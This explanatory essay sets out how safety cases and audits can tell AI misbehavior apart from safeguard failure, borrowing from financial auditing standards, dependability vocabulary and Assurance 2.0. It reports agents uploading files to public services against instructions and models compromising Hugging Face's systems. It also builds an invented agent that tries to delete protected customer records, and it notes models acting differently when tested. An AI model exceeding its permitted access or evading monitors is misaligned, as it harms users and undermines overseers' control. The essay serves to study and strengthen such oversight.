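# Distinguishing observed AI misbehavior from evidence of safeguard failure in safety cases and audits

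## What is the difference between a model misbehaving and a safeguard failing?

Misbehavior and safeguard failure are separate findings. Misbehavior is an act by a model that its developer or operator did not intend or permit. A safeguard, which auditors call a control, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a filter or a human reviewer. A safeguard failure is a judgment that a safeguard did not meet its stated requirement. The two findings often appear in the same log and the same news story, and are easy to report as one.

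In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior by its models. In one of them, cooperating AI agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services although their instructions limited them to local files (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This was misbehavior because it broke the instructions, but the upload alone doesn't show whether a safeguard failed. To determine that, one would have to know whether there was a safeguard between the agents and the public internet, and what OpenAI required it to do.

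### Safety cases

Much of the argument over such incidents now centers on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its top claim might be, for instance, that a reactor can run at full power without unacceptable risk. Smaller claims support the top claim, evidence such as test results supports the smaller claims, and the argument explains why the evidence is good enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the case must state the conditions under which the argument holds, which they call its scope. They also say the top claim must concern an outcome. A developer who shows that it followed the design standard or ran the best available tests has not yet explained why the system is safe enough, and the reader assumes it is not until the argument is convincing.

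The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Most other industries adopted them after disasters of their own. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that the first would require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Railways adopted the method after a fire at King's Cross and a derailment at Clapham, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explained that developers and operators had normally complied with prescriptive codes, but now had to argue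 for the safety of their own systems. The reasoning was that they know best how to reach a safety goal, especially where technology changes faster than the rules.

A safety case can also be worth very little. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the accident to warn that safety cases can decay into paperwork. They also concede to critics that there is no robust evidence that the method is effective, and that industries adopt it because it looks sensible. The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, was still working on the paperwork problem in June 2026. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*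 (2026) announced shorter guidance, meant to help return safety cases to their original purpose as practical operating documents.

AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024. Their systems change quickly, and a safety case lets them choose methods that suit each system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing risk, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward, for the most capable models). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".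 Developers also face outside pressure. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent checks on safety claims.

A safety case can separate claims about a model's conduct from claims about safeguards from the start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of numbered claims about misalignment, which is roughly a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Some concern the models themselves, such as the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Others are that catastrophic harm from misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Misbehavior is evidence against the claims about conduct, but it weakens the claims about mitigation only if a safeguard should have stopped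 the act and did not.

### Four questions to ask first

An observation records what a model or safeguard did under stated conditions, without judging it. For example, "At 14:02 the agent issued a command to delete the file, and the command returned an error" is an observation. "The block works" is a verdict, which requires a criterion, the stated requirement used to judge the safeguard. A verdict usually also requires a demand, an occasion when a safeguard in force should act. The demand for a smoke alarm is smoke, so an owner learns little about whether the alarm works from a year without smoke.

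Anyone about to call something a safeguard failure can ask:

1. Was the safeguard in force at the time?
2. Did anything call upon it to act?
3. What did its criterion require it to do?
4. Did it do that?

The criterion for safeguard failure should be written down before an incident occurs. Otherwise, a reviewer who supplies it afterwards will be tempted to fit it to what happened.

In an invented example, a company lets a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself, work on its billing software. The agent has no permission to delete a file that holds customer records. One criterion in the company's safety case is that whenever the agent is running, a block is on and refuses every attempt by the agent to delete a protected file. The table compares three possible weeks at this company with one at a company that made no such promise.

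| What happened | Block in force? | Demand on it? | Misbehavior? | Safeguard failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the file and the block refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent tries to delete the file, and the block lets the command through | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent deletes the file at a company that never promised a block | No block existed | No | Yes | No block to fail, though the design may be at fault |
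| The agent leaves the file alone, and an engineer later finds the block switched off | No, against the criterion | No | No | Yes |

If the block stops the deletion, the agent has misbehaved but the safeguard has not failed. The company has learned that its agent will attempt such a deletion, and it has weak evidence, from one trial, that the block works.

A missing file doesn't by itself show that the block failed. If the log shows only that the block was on and the file is gone, a colleague may have deleted the file by hand, in which case the block had nothing to refuse. The verdict in the table depends on a record that the agent's own command reached the block and went through.

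If nobody claimed that a safeguard would block a behavior, no safeguard failed when the behavior occurred. Whether the company should have had such a safeguard is a question of design, which auditors keep separate from whether a well-designed safeguard worked in operation.

The switched-off block is a safeguard failure, even though the agent did not misbehave and there was no demand on the block. Ordinarily, a safeguard's performance can't be assessed for a period when it was not in force. But here the criterion required the block to be on whenever the agent was running, so having it off breached the criterion. If the company had promised only that the block would refuse deletions while it was on, there would have been no breach that week, though it would still be unclear who was supposed to keep the block running.

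One could object that the blocked deletion was a safeguard failure after all, because training is also a safeguard and should have kept the agent from trying. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* supports this view. It lists model alignment as the first of OpenAI's safeguards, followed by sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, and alignment here means getting the model itself to behave as intended, largely through training. The objection is fair, so a claim that a safeguard failed should name the safeguard. The block met its criterion. Whether the training met its own depends on whether it was required to prevent every attempt or only to make attempts rare. Anthropic's claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low is closer to the second, more tolerant standard, and a single harmless attempt does not refute it.

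### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing had a vocabulary for much of this long before current AI systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Errors sometimes produce failures, but many never reach the user. A fault that has not yet produced an error is called dormant.

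In these terms the switched-off block is a configuration fault, a wrong setting that lies dormant until a deletion attempt activates it. Someone who applies the 2004 definitions strictly could deny that anything failed that week, since the block never delivered the wrong service. An auditor with the "always on" criterion would record a failure. The two disagree about what the block's service is. Avižienis and colleagues list availability, defined as readiness for correct service, among the attributes that a specification can demand. If the specification demands availability of the block, the two verdicts are much closer.

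They also treat every system as a set of components that are systems in their own right, so a component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system. The refused deletion fits this well. The agent was a component, and it failed when it attempted the deletion. That attempt was a fault in the larger system of agent, block and engineers, and the block kept it from becoming a failure of that system.

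According to the same taxonomy, a detection mechanism can fail by missing a real loss of service or by signaling one that has not occurred. A false alarm is another way a safeguard can fail without the model misbehaving. If the operator asks the agent to clear out some temporary files and the block stops the deletion, the agent has done nothing wrong, but the block has failed any criterion that covers permitted deletions.

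Deciding whether a safeguard failed still takes judgment. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because a system may comply with its specification and still do something its users cannot accept. The specification is then at fault, and people may discover this only from the consequences. For example, the company's list of protected files might omit one that everybody would have wanted on it, and the block would let the deletion through exactly as specified. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineering traditionally concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. The growth of autonomous machines has forced engineers to examine that assumption. Evidence that the block worked as specified therefore doesn't establish that it was designed well.

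### Mistaking one for the other

A company that treats misbehavior as proof of safeguard failure will raise false alarms, replacing a block that was working and leaving alone an agent that keeps trying to delete things. The same mistake makes incident counts misleading. One level of Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set figure. McDermid and colleagues observe that the harms at that level are so severe that any number above zero seems too high. They make sense of the target by counting an "incident" each time a mitigation is triggered, since several mitigations would have to fail before anyone was harmed. On that reading, an incident is a demand on a safeguard, and often the safeguard met it. Anyone who reads the count as a number of failures will rank a developer that logs every refused deletion below one that logs none, which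 gives developers a reason to log less.

The opposite mistake is to excuse a safeguard failure, for example by attributing everything to the model. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six cases from September as "unexpected or concerning model behavior". That is a fair label for observations, but a reader who stops there will look for the remedy only in the model. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic cyber controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI models under evaluation compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged to Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch the misbehavior, and also said that models had advanced faster than it could have predicted. Faster progress alone would have been a poor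 explanation, because it helps explain what the models tried but leaves open why nothing stopped them.

A lack of incidents also doesn't show that a safeguard works. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI tend to argue that a system is safe to release because it does nothing bad when tested. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. The same complaint applies to the week in which the agent behaved well while the block was off. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's conduct would find no incident and could easily conclude that the block had worked. To find out that it was off, the reviewer has to check the block itself, by reading its settings or sending it a test deletion.

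## How do auditors decide that a deviation means a control is deficient?

Financial auditors have detailed rules for deciding what a lapse shows about a control, and many of those rules carry over to AI safeguards. A deviation is a single instance in which a control did not operate as prescribed, such as a payment sent without its required second signature. A control is deficient if its design or operation doesn't allow employees, in their normal work, to prevent or detect errors in time. To decide whether a deviation shows a deficiency, the auditor has to find out why it happened, whether it is likely to happen again and what else would have caught the error.

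In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 began requiring those auditors to report on a company's internal control as well as its accounts, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the standard for that work. The auditor tests whether the controls are well designed and whether they operate as designed, works out what any deviations mean, judges how severe any deficiencies are, and then forms an opinion on the company's internal control as a whole.

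### Design and operation

Every test starts from a control objective, the specific target a control must meet. Suppose a company wants no improper payment above $50,000 to leave its accounts, so it requires a second manager to approve each payment of that size. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would meet the objective if competent people with the proper authority operated it exactly as prescribed. A common method is the walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records and questions the staff involved. If the walkthrough shows that a clerk can split a $90,000 invoice into two payments of $45,000, the control has a design failure, because an improper payment could get out even if the second manager did her job perfectly. A company also has a design failure if it lacks a control that the objective requires.

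A well-designed control can still fail in operation, so the auditor checks that it operates as designed and that the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. Payment approval, for example, fails in operation if payments go out unsigned, or if the manager signs every payment without understanding what she is approving.

Tests of design and operation both apply to a block meant to stop a coding agent from deleting protected files. If the company left customer records off the list of protected files, the block has a design failure, and the company would rewrite the list. A tester who tries only the listed files will never find this failure. If the records are on the list and the block lets the agent delete them, the block has an operating failure, and the company would repair it. A company that never promised a block has a design failure only if its own objective required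 one.

### What one deviation shows

A control can have deviations and still be effective. The PCAOB reasons that internal control depends on people, who have lapses of judgment and attention, so it can give reasonable but not absolute assurance. When auditors find a deviation, they must consider how it changes the risk they attach to the control, how much more evidence they need, and whether the control is operating effectively.

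Much depends on the cause, which the auditor can't tell from the deviation alone. Suppose the auditor finds one large payment without a second approval. If the manager who gives second approvals was ill that day and her deputy checked the payment the next morning, the control may well be effective. If a software update in June stopped sending payments to her, many other payments also went through without her approval.

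What the auditor expected to find also matters. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, which illustrates a separate US auditing standard, describes an auditor who plans a test expecting no deviations. If the auditor then finds one, they can't treat it as negligible, because the sample no longer gives the confidence the test was meant to provide.

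For an AI safeguard, the tolerance for deviations has to come from the criterion. The block's criterion was to refuse every attempt, so a single deletion that gets through breaches it, whereas one miss is unsurprising from a monitor that only has to flag 95 percent of attempts. Automation also matters. The PCAOB points out that fully automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns through human failure. If a simple software block lets a command through once, it will probably let the same command through again. An AI monitor whose answers vary from one run to the next is more like the manager.

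Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. This is reasonable because an auditor who calls a control effective is making a claim about many occasions, but the tests covered only some of them. A few clear lapses with a known cause can refute that claim, even though a few successes would leave most of it unchecked. For example, if a control is supposed to block deletions of protected files, twenty refused attempts are modest evidence that it works, but one logged deletion shows that it doesn't block every attempt.

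This rule is consistent with the tolerance for deviations. Auditors need less evidence to fail a control than to pass it, but the evidence must still show that the control fell short of what it had to do, which an isolated late signature often doesn't.

### How severe is the deficiency?

Auditors classify each deficiency they find at one of three levels of severity. The levels are defined in terms of misstatements, which are errors or omissions in a company's accounts, whether accidental or fraudulent. A misstatement is material if it is important enough to matter to investors. The audit committee is the part of the board that oversees financial reporting.

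| Rung | Test | Whom the auditor must tell in writing | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management | None by itself |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee | None by itself |
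| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past the controls | Management and the audit committee | Adverse |

A deficiency's severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. The likelihood only has to reach a "reasonable possibility", which means anything more than remote. An earlier version of the standard used the phrase "more than remote", but some auditors took it to mean a much lower likelihood than the board intended. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the original form of today's standard, changed the wording but kept the threshold. Auditors can judge the likelihood without giving a percentage. They must also consider deficiencies together, because several small ones that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

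A company could use a similar severity scale for its coding agent's controls if it first decided what counts as material, which might be the permanent loss of any customer record. A control that blocks deletions but sends its alerts to the wrong engineer would then have a deficiency. If the control also let some deletions through, but a well-tested backup could restore every record, the deficiency might be significant. Without a backup, it would be a material weakness.

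The severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, because the PCAOB wanted auditors to find material weaknesses before they led to material misstatements. If severity did depend on a misstatement having occurred, a company with a serious weakness could pass its audit every year until one did.

*In the Matter of Wayne Gray, CPA* (2016) describes an auditor who lost his right to practice before the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after he underrated the severity of a control problem. Gray led the outside audit of Magnum Hunter Resources, an oil and gas company that grew from $6 million in revenue in 2009 to more than $100 million in 2011, largely through acquisitions. Its accounting department could not keep up, and in February 2012 a consulting firm warned of a "substantial risk" of error. Gray told the audit committee that the company's internal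 control was inadequate because its accounting staff was too small and badly organized, but he rated the problem a significant deficiency, partly because the audit had found no material errors. Management made the same judgment for the same reason. Companies don't have to disclose significant deficiencies publicly, and Magnum Hunter reported that its controls were effective.

In November 2012 the company had to correct its accounts for the second quarter of that year. The person responsible for reviewing a calculation had signed off on it without reviewing it, and Gray traced the error to the staffing problem. The SEC based its finding against Gray on what he knew in February, not on the later error. It found that his rating was already wrong then because he had asked whether an error had happened instead of whether one reasonably could. Gray settled without admitting or denying the findings,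 and could apply for reinstatement after a year.

By the same reasoning, if an engineer finds the block switched off, the lapse is no less serious because the agent behaved well that week. The reviewer should ask how likely the agent was to attempt a deletion, which files it could reach, and what else could have stopped it. Earlier attempts that the block refused are useful evidence. Actual harm can also inform the judgment, but the reviewer doesn't have to wait for it.

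Auditors find this rule hard to follow. Some commenters on the 2007 standard told the PCAOB that auditors often identified material weaknesses only after discovering a material misstatement. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while the errors were going on, and the share fell over time. A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134, about one in five, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the correction, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). These samples show that many serious weaknesses were reported only after they had led to errors, but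 they can't show how often auditors judge severity correctly overall, because they leave out companies whose weaknesses never led to an error.

### Who or what else would have caught it?

Sometimes the auditor finds a material misstatement in the accounts before the company does. Even when the company corrects it before investors see the wrong figure, the misstatement is an indicator of a material weakness if the circumstances suggest that the company's own controls would not have detected it. This is because the auditor's work is not part of the company's internal control.

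PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) describes an audit in which the auditors' valuation specialist found that a company had recorded some assets at values outside any reasonable range, using assumptions it could not support. The company made a large correction, but the auditors never asked why its controls had not caught the unsupported assumptions, so they failed to identify the deficiency. An AI developer can make the same mistake when an outside tester reports that an agent has deleted a protected file. Restoring the file deals with the harm, but the developer still needs to know whether its own monitoring would have found the deletion, and how soon.

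The 2007 PCAOB release explains that an auditor may see an indicator of material weakness and still conclude that there is none, and that the list of indicators is not a checklist. If the developer's own staff would have caught the deletion in a log review the next morning, the outside tester's earlier discovery doesn't show that the log review is deficient.

The log review in this example is a compensating control, which achieves the objective of another control that did not work properly. A compensating control can reduce the severity of a deficiency, but only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Otherwise a company could excuse any broken control by citing a cursory review. The PCAOB's inspectors found auditors who had accepted a compensating control as effective even though it had missed an error larger than their own materiality threshold. At Magnum Hunter,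 the chief accounting officer signed off on a quarterly report five days after the company had filed it. Because he was the highest-ranking officer with an accounting background, nobody else's review could compensate for his late one.

Whether one control compensates for another depends on the objective. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives the example of a company that puts security tags on its stock and also counts the stock regularly. If the tags fail, thieves may take goods, but an effective count will show the loss, so the accounts will be right. The failed tags are therefore not a material weakness in financial reporting, but the count would not compensate for them if the objective were to stop theft.

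AI developers should be careful with this distinction, because many of their safeguards detect problems after they happen. A nightly backup compensates for a faulty block if the objective is to keep the customer records and the backup includes the right files. The company might still lose the records added since the previous night, so it has to decide whether that loss is material. A backup doesn't help if the objective is to keep the records private and the agent has posted them on a public website, and although the company could learn of the leak from an alert the next morning, the alert can't undo it.

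### What makes evidence good enough?

PCAOB's *AS 1105* separates the quantity of evidence from its quality. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and the auditor needs more when the risk is higher and less when the quality is better. Evidence is appropriate if it is both relevant and reliable. Collecting more poor evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality. For example, an auditor can't tell from thousands of log entries showing that the block allowed harmless commands whether it refuses harmful ones.

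Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Original documents are more reliable than copies. When auditors use information that the company produced, they must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls for ensuring that it is. For a coding agent, this means checking the log before relying on it. If the agent has permission to edit the log, or the logging system drops entries when it is busy, a log that shows no deletions is weak evidence that the agent deleted nothing.

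A newer rule covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to the auditor. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent this. A reviewer could treat a cloud provider's records the same way if they arrive through the AI developer.

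The PCAOB also ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with examples for the payment control and the block.

| Test | Payment approval | Block on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager how she approves payments | Ask an engineer whether the block was on |
| Observation | Watch her approve some payments | Watch the agent work with the block on |
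| Inspection | Read the approval records | Read the block's settings and log |
| Re-performance | Review the same payments independently and compare the decisions | Decide independently which logged commands the block should have refused, and compare |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. An AI model's explanation of what it did is best treated as an answer to an inquiry, useful for deciding where to look next. Observation shows only what happened while the auditor was watching, and the PCAOB warns that being observed may change how people perform a procedure. AI evaluators similarly worry that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Re-performance is stronger because the auditor repeats the work instead of relying on someone else's account of the result. For a control on deletions, though, if the log contains no attempted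 deletions, the reviewer has nothing to re-perform and has to send a test deletion.

Auditors sometimes pick items because they look suspicious or risky. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project the results to the whole population. If testers write 50 commands that they think the block will handle badly, and it mishandles ten, they have found ten problems to fix but haven't shown that it mishandles a fifth of the commands it receives in normal use.

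The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control is effective from finding no misstatements in the accounts. Feakins and colleagues base their complaint about AI safety cases on the same point. A clean result may lower the auditor's estimate of the risk, and so reduce the amount of testing, but the auditor still has to test the control directly.

### From the tests to an opinion

At the end, the auditor forms an opinion from all the evidence, including the tests of controls, any misstatements found during the audit of the accounts, and any deficiencies. If there is even one material weakness on the date the opinion covers, the opinion must be adverse, however many other controls are good. The exception is when limits on the audit prevent the auditor from giving an opinion.

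A favorable opinion covers only material weaknesses, and only as of a particular date. Auditors don't have to search for less severe deficiencies, so the PCAOB forbids them to report that they found none. If a company replaces a faulty control before the opinion date, and the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor can give an opinion on internal control without testing the old one. Plans to fix a control later don't count. A reviewer investigating an AI incident, by contrast, usually needs to know whether the safeguard in force at the time was deficient, which tests of a replacement can't show.

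### How far does the comparison hold?

Financial controls, like AI safeguards, may face adversaries who look for ways around them. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error, and that employees can defeat them by colluding or managers by overriding them. AI reviewers can directly apply its advice to auditors, which is to look for controls that address these risks and to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

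The bigger difference is that an AI system may change much more often than an accounting system. In some cases auditors may rely on an earlier test of an automated control without repeating it, if they verify that the control has not changed and that the company's controls over its software remain effective. But an unchanged control can still stop being effective. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts, which fails once the company starts to record negative amounts there. An AI developer may face this problem every few weeks, when it installs a new model or gives the agent new tools while the code of the block stays the same. The block's earlier refusals are then weak evidence of how it will perform after the change, so the safest course is to test it again each time.

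Severity is also harder to judge for AI incidents than for accounting errors. If a company overstates an account, the error generally can't exceed the recorded amount, which gives the auditor an upper limit. Understatements have no such limit, and AI incidents are more like those because no recorded figure limits the harm an agent could do with access to customer records. A reviewer can still rank deficiencies by what the agent could reach and whether anyone could reverse the damage, but will often have to argue for a threshold, whereas an accountant could take one from established practice.

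Design failures can also be hard to tell from operating failures when the safeguard is a filter that is itself a trained AI model. The company can specify what a command block should do with each command and check that it does, but nobody can specify in advance how a trained filter will treat every request. If the filter misses a request, it may be good enough overall and have failed in operation, or that kind of filter may be unable to meet the objective however well it runs. One miss isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the reviewer should record it as a deviation until further tests settle the question.

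The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on criteria. Accounting rules define the correct entry in most cases. For internal control, SEC rules require management to base its evaluation on a recognized framework from a body that followed due process, including public comment, and the auditor must use the same framework. The best known comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). AI developers have few agreed criteria and largely write their own. An outside reviewer can use auditors' methods to check whether a block met its developer's criterion. The reviewer can also object that the criterion was too lenient, but has no accepted framework to cite.

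## How does a safety case get from an observation to a claim about a safeguard?

Auditors have standards for turning test results into an opinion. People who write AI safety cases have no such standard, so they have to write out why a result bears on a safeguard. One method is Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out for critical systems in general in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have since refined.

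*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) brings evidence into an argument in two steps. The first step is to make a measurement claim, which states only which test someone ran and what it returned. The second is to move from there to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for safety. Suppose testers send the block on the coding agent twenty commands to delete protected files, and it refuses them all. The measurement claim is that this version of the block refused all twenty commands in this test. The useful claim is that the block will refuse the deletions the agent attempts at work.

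In Assurance 2.0, a theory is the stated justification for moving from the measurement claim to the claim about the safeguard. For a safeguard that blocks commands, the theory might be that the test commands resemble the ones the agent will send and that the block in use is the one the testers tried. Either part could be false even if the measurement claim is true. Writing the theory down lets a reviewer challenge it.

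Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write that without a claim to support, one has "merely data". For example, a transcript of an agent deleting a file is not evidence until someone states which claim it counts for or against.

### The bullet holes

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that came back damaged from combat. It then asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where extra armor would save the most planes.

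| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most holes, but the count covered only the planes that survived. The measurement claim should therefore be that the fuselage is the part that can take the heaviest damage without the plane being lost. The useful claim that the fuselage most needs armor would rest on a different measurement claim, that the fuselage suffers the heaviest damage. The Air Force had asked about survival, not damage, and writing down a theory that connects the two requires asking which planes were counted. Planes with badly damaged engines had not come home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where there were no holes.

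An AI company could easily make the same mistake by counting the harmful commands its monitor flagged, finding that most were deletions, and concluding that deletions are its main problem. The count covers only the commands the monitor caught, and those that did the most harm may be of a kind the monitor never flags.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described this joining step in 1958. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (2013) summarizes his scheme as data supporting a claim, backed by a warrant. The warrant is whatever entitles someone to go from the data to the claim, so a critic can accept all the data and still reject the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the term, but rather than have every author invent new warrants, they want specialists to develop and check theories separately, for example on what a given kind of software testing can show. Someone writing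 a safety case can then cite the theory and argue only that it applies.

Claims about what was measured can also need correcting. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and amended it three days later. The amendment clarified that red-teamers, who attack a system to find weaknesses, had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. To use that test as evidence about the full system, a reader has to infer from the component to the whole.

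### How much does a result weigh?

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against measuring evidence by how probable the claim looks once the evidence is in, because the claim may have looked just as probable before. A reviewer who was 95 percent sure that a safeguard worked before a test and is 96 percent sure afterwards has learned little from the test.

One of the measures they recommend instead came out of wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It compares how likely the evidence (E) would be if the claim (C) were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

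weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the evidence is irrelevant to the claim. The evidence supports the claim if the logarithm is positive and counts against it if the logarithm is negative. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true.

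Suppose testers send a monitor 20 harmful commands in independent attempts, and it misses one. If the monitor's true miss rate is *m*, the probability of exactly one miss is 20 × *m* × (1 − *m*)<sup>19</sup>, because the miss could occur on any of the 20 attempts and the monitor must catch the other 19.

| True miss rate | Probability of exactly one miss in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.165 |
| 5% | 0.377 |
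| 20% | 0.058 |

Suppose the claim is that the monitor's miss rate is 1 percent, and the alternative is that it is 20 percent. The probability of exactly one miss in 20 commands is 0.165 under the claim and 0.058 under the alternative. The ratio is about 2.9 to 1 in favor of the claim, a weight of about +0.46 in base-10 logarithms. The result supports the safeguard even though it includes a miss, because a monitor with a 20 percent miss rate would miss four of 20 commands on average. A reviewer who began with even odds should now be about 74 percent confident in the claim.

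If the alternative is a 5 percent miss rate, the same result counts against the claim. The ratio is 0.165 to 0.377, which favors the worse monitor by about 2.3 to 1, and the weight is about −0.36. Whether one miss counts for or against the claim therefore depends on the alternative the reviewer considers, and in practice "not-C" covers many possible miss rates. A reviewer who thinks 5 and 20 percent are equally likely if the claim is false would average the two probabilities, get about 0.22, and find that the result counts slightly against the claim.

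The arithmetic also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 20 commands are 20 wordings of a single request, they amount to something closer to one attempt. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that after a long run of successes, another success is expected and so adds little weight. They advise looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the block's code, which could still reveal a flaw after every test has passed.

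### Rebutting, undercutting and leaving alone

A defeater is a doubt or objection that, if it stands, undermines a claim or a step in the argument. Safety engineers have adopted the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two main kinds. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt it. If someone argues that a bridge is safe because an inspector passed it, the bridge's collapse would rebut the conclusion. Evidence that the inspector never visited the bridge would undercut the argument, though the bridge might still be safe.

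A single transcript can affect different claims in different ways. Suppose the coding agent runs short of disk space in the sixth hour of a job. It sends a command to delete the customer records, and the block stops it. The company's safety case contains three claims about such an event.

| Claim | Support before the event | Effect of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "The model will not attempt this" | No attempts in 400 test sessions | Rebuts the claim |
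| "The barrier will stop it" | Twenty refused test deletions | Leaves the claim standing, with one more refusal in its favor |
| "Our tests would have warned us" | The tests caught a version of the agent that engineers had trained to delete files, and the company believed that the test tasks resembled real work | Undercuts the support, because no test lasted more than an hour |

The company has to give up its claim about attempts but can keep its claim about the block. If the agent had mistyped the file's name, the command would have failed without the block, so the refusal would not be evidence that the block works.

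The claim about the tests is harder to judge. It might still be true, because the company may have updated the agent after testing it, and rerunning the same tests might have caught the new version. But the company no longer has a reason to believe the claim. If it also relied on those 400 sessions to show that the agent won't email records to outsiders, that claim is now in doubt too, even though the transcript contains no email. A developer who fixes only the behavior in the transcript will miss this.

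The effect on the rest of the safety case is limited. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater that stands normally makes the claim it targets "unsupported". The claim becomes false only if the defeater is its exact negation. A false claim lower down makes the claim above it unsupported, never false, because inferring that the higher claim is false would be a logical fallacy (denying the antecedent). So if the company's top claim was that the agent will not destroy customer records, and part of the argument was that the agent would never try, the top claim is now unsupported, but the records are still there. A reviewer would need further evidence to conclude that the system is unsafe. But if the company needed a supported safety case to keep the agent running, it doesn't have one until it repairs the argument.

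The company can respond to the defeater by changing the argument or the system, or by showing that the defeater was mistaken. It may also accept the defeater as a residual doubt if the flaw is insignificant. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for raising a defeater, its severity and the assumptions behind it, especially when someone dismisses it. A company that dismisses the disk-space incident as a fluke should therefore record why it doesn't expect another.

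### When the safeguard is the model's own conduct

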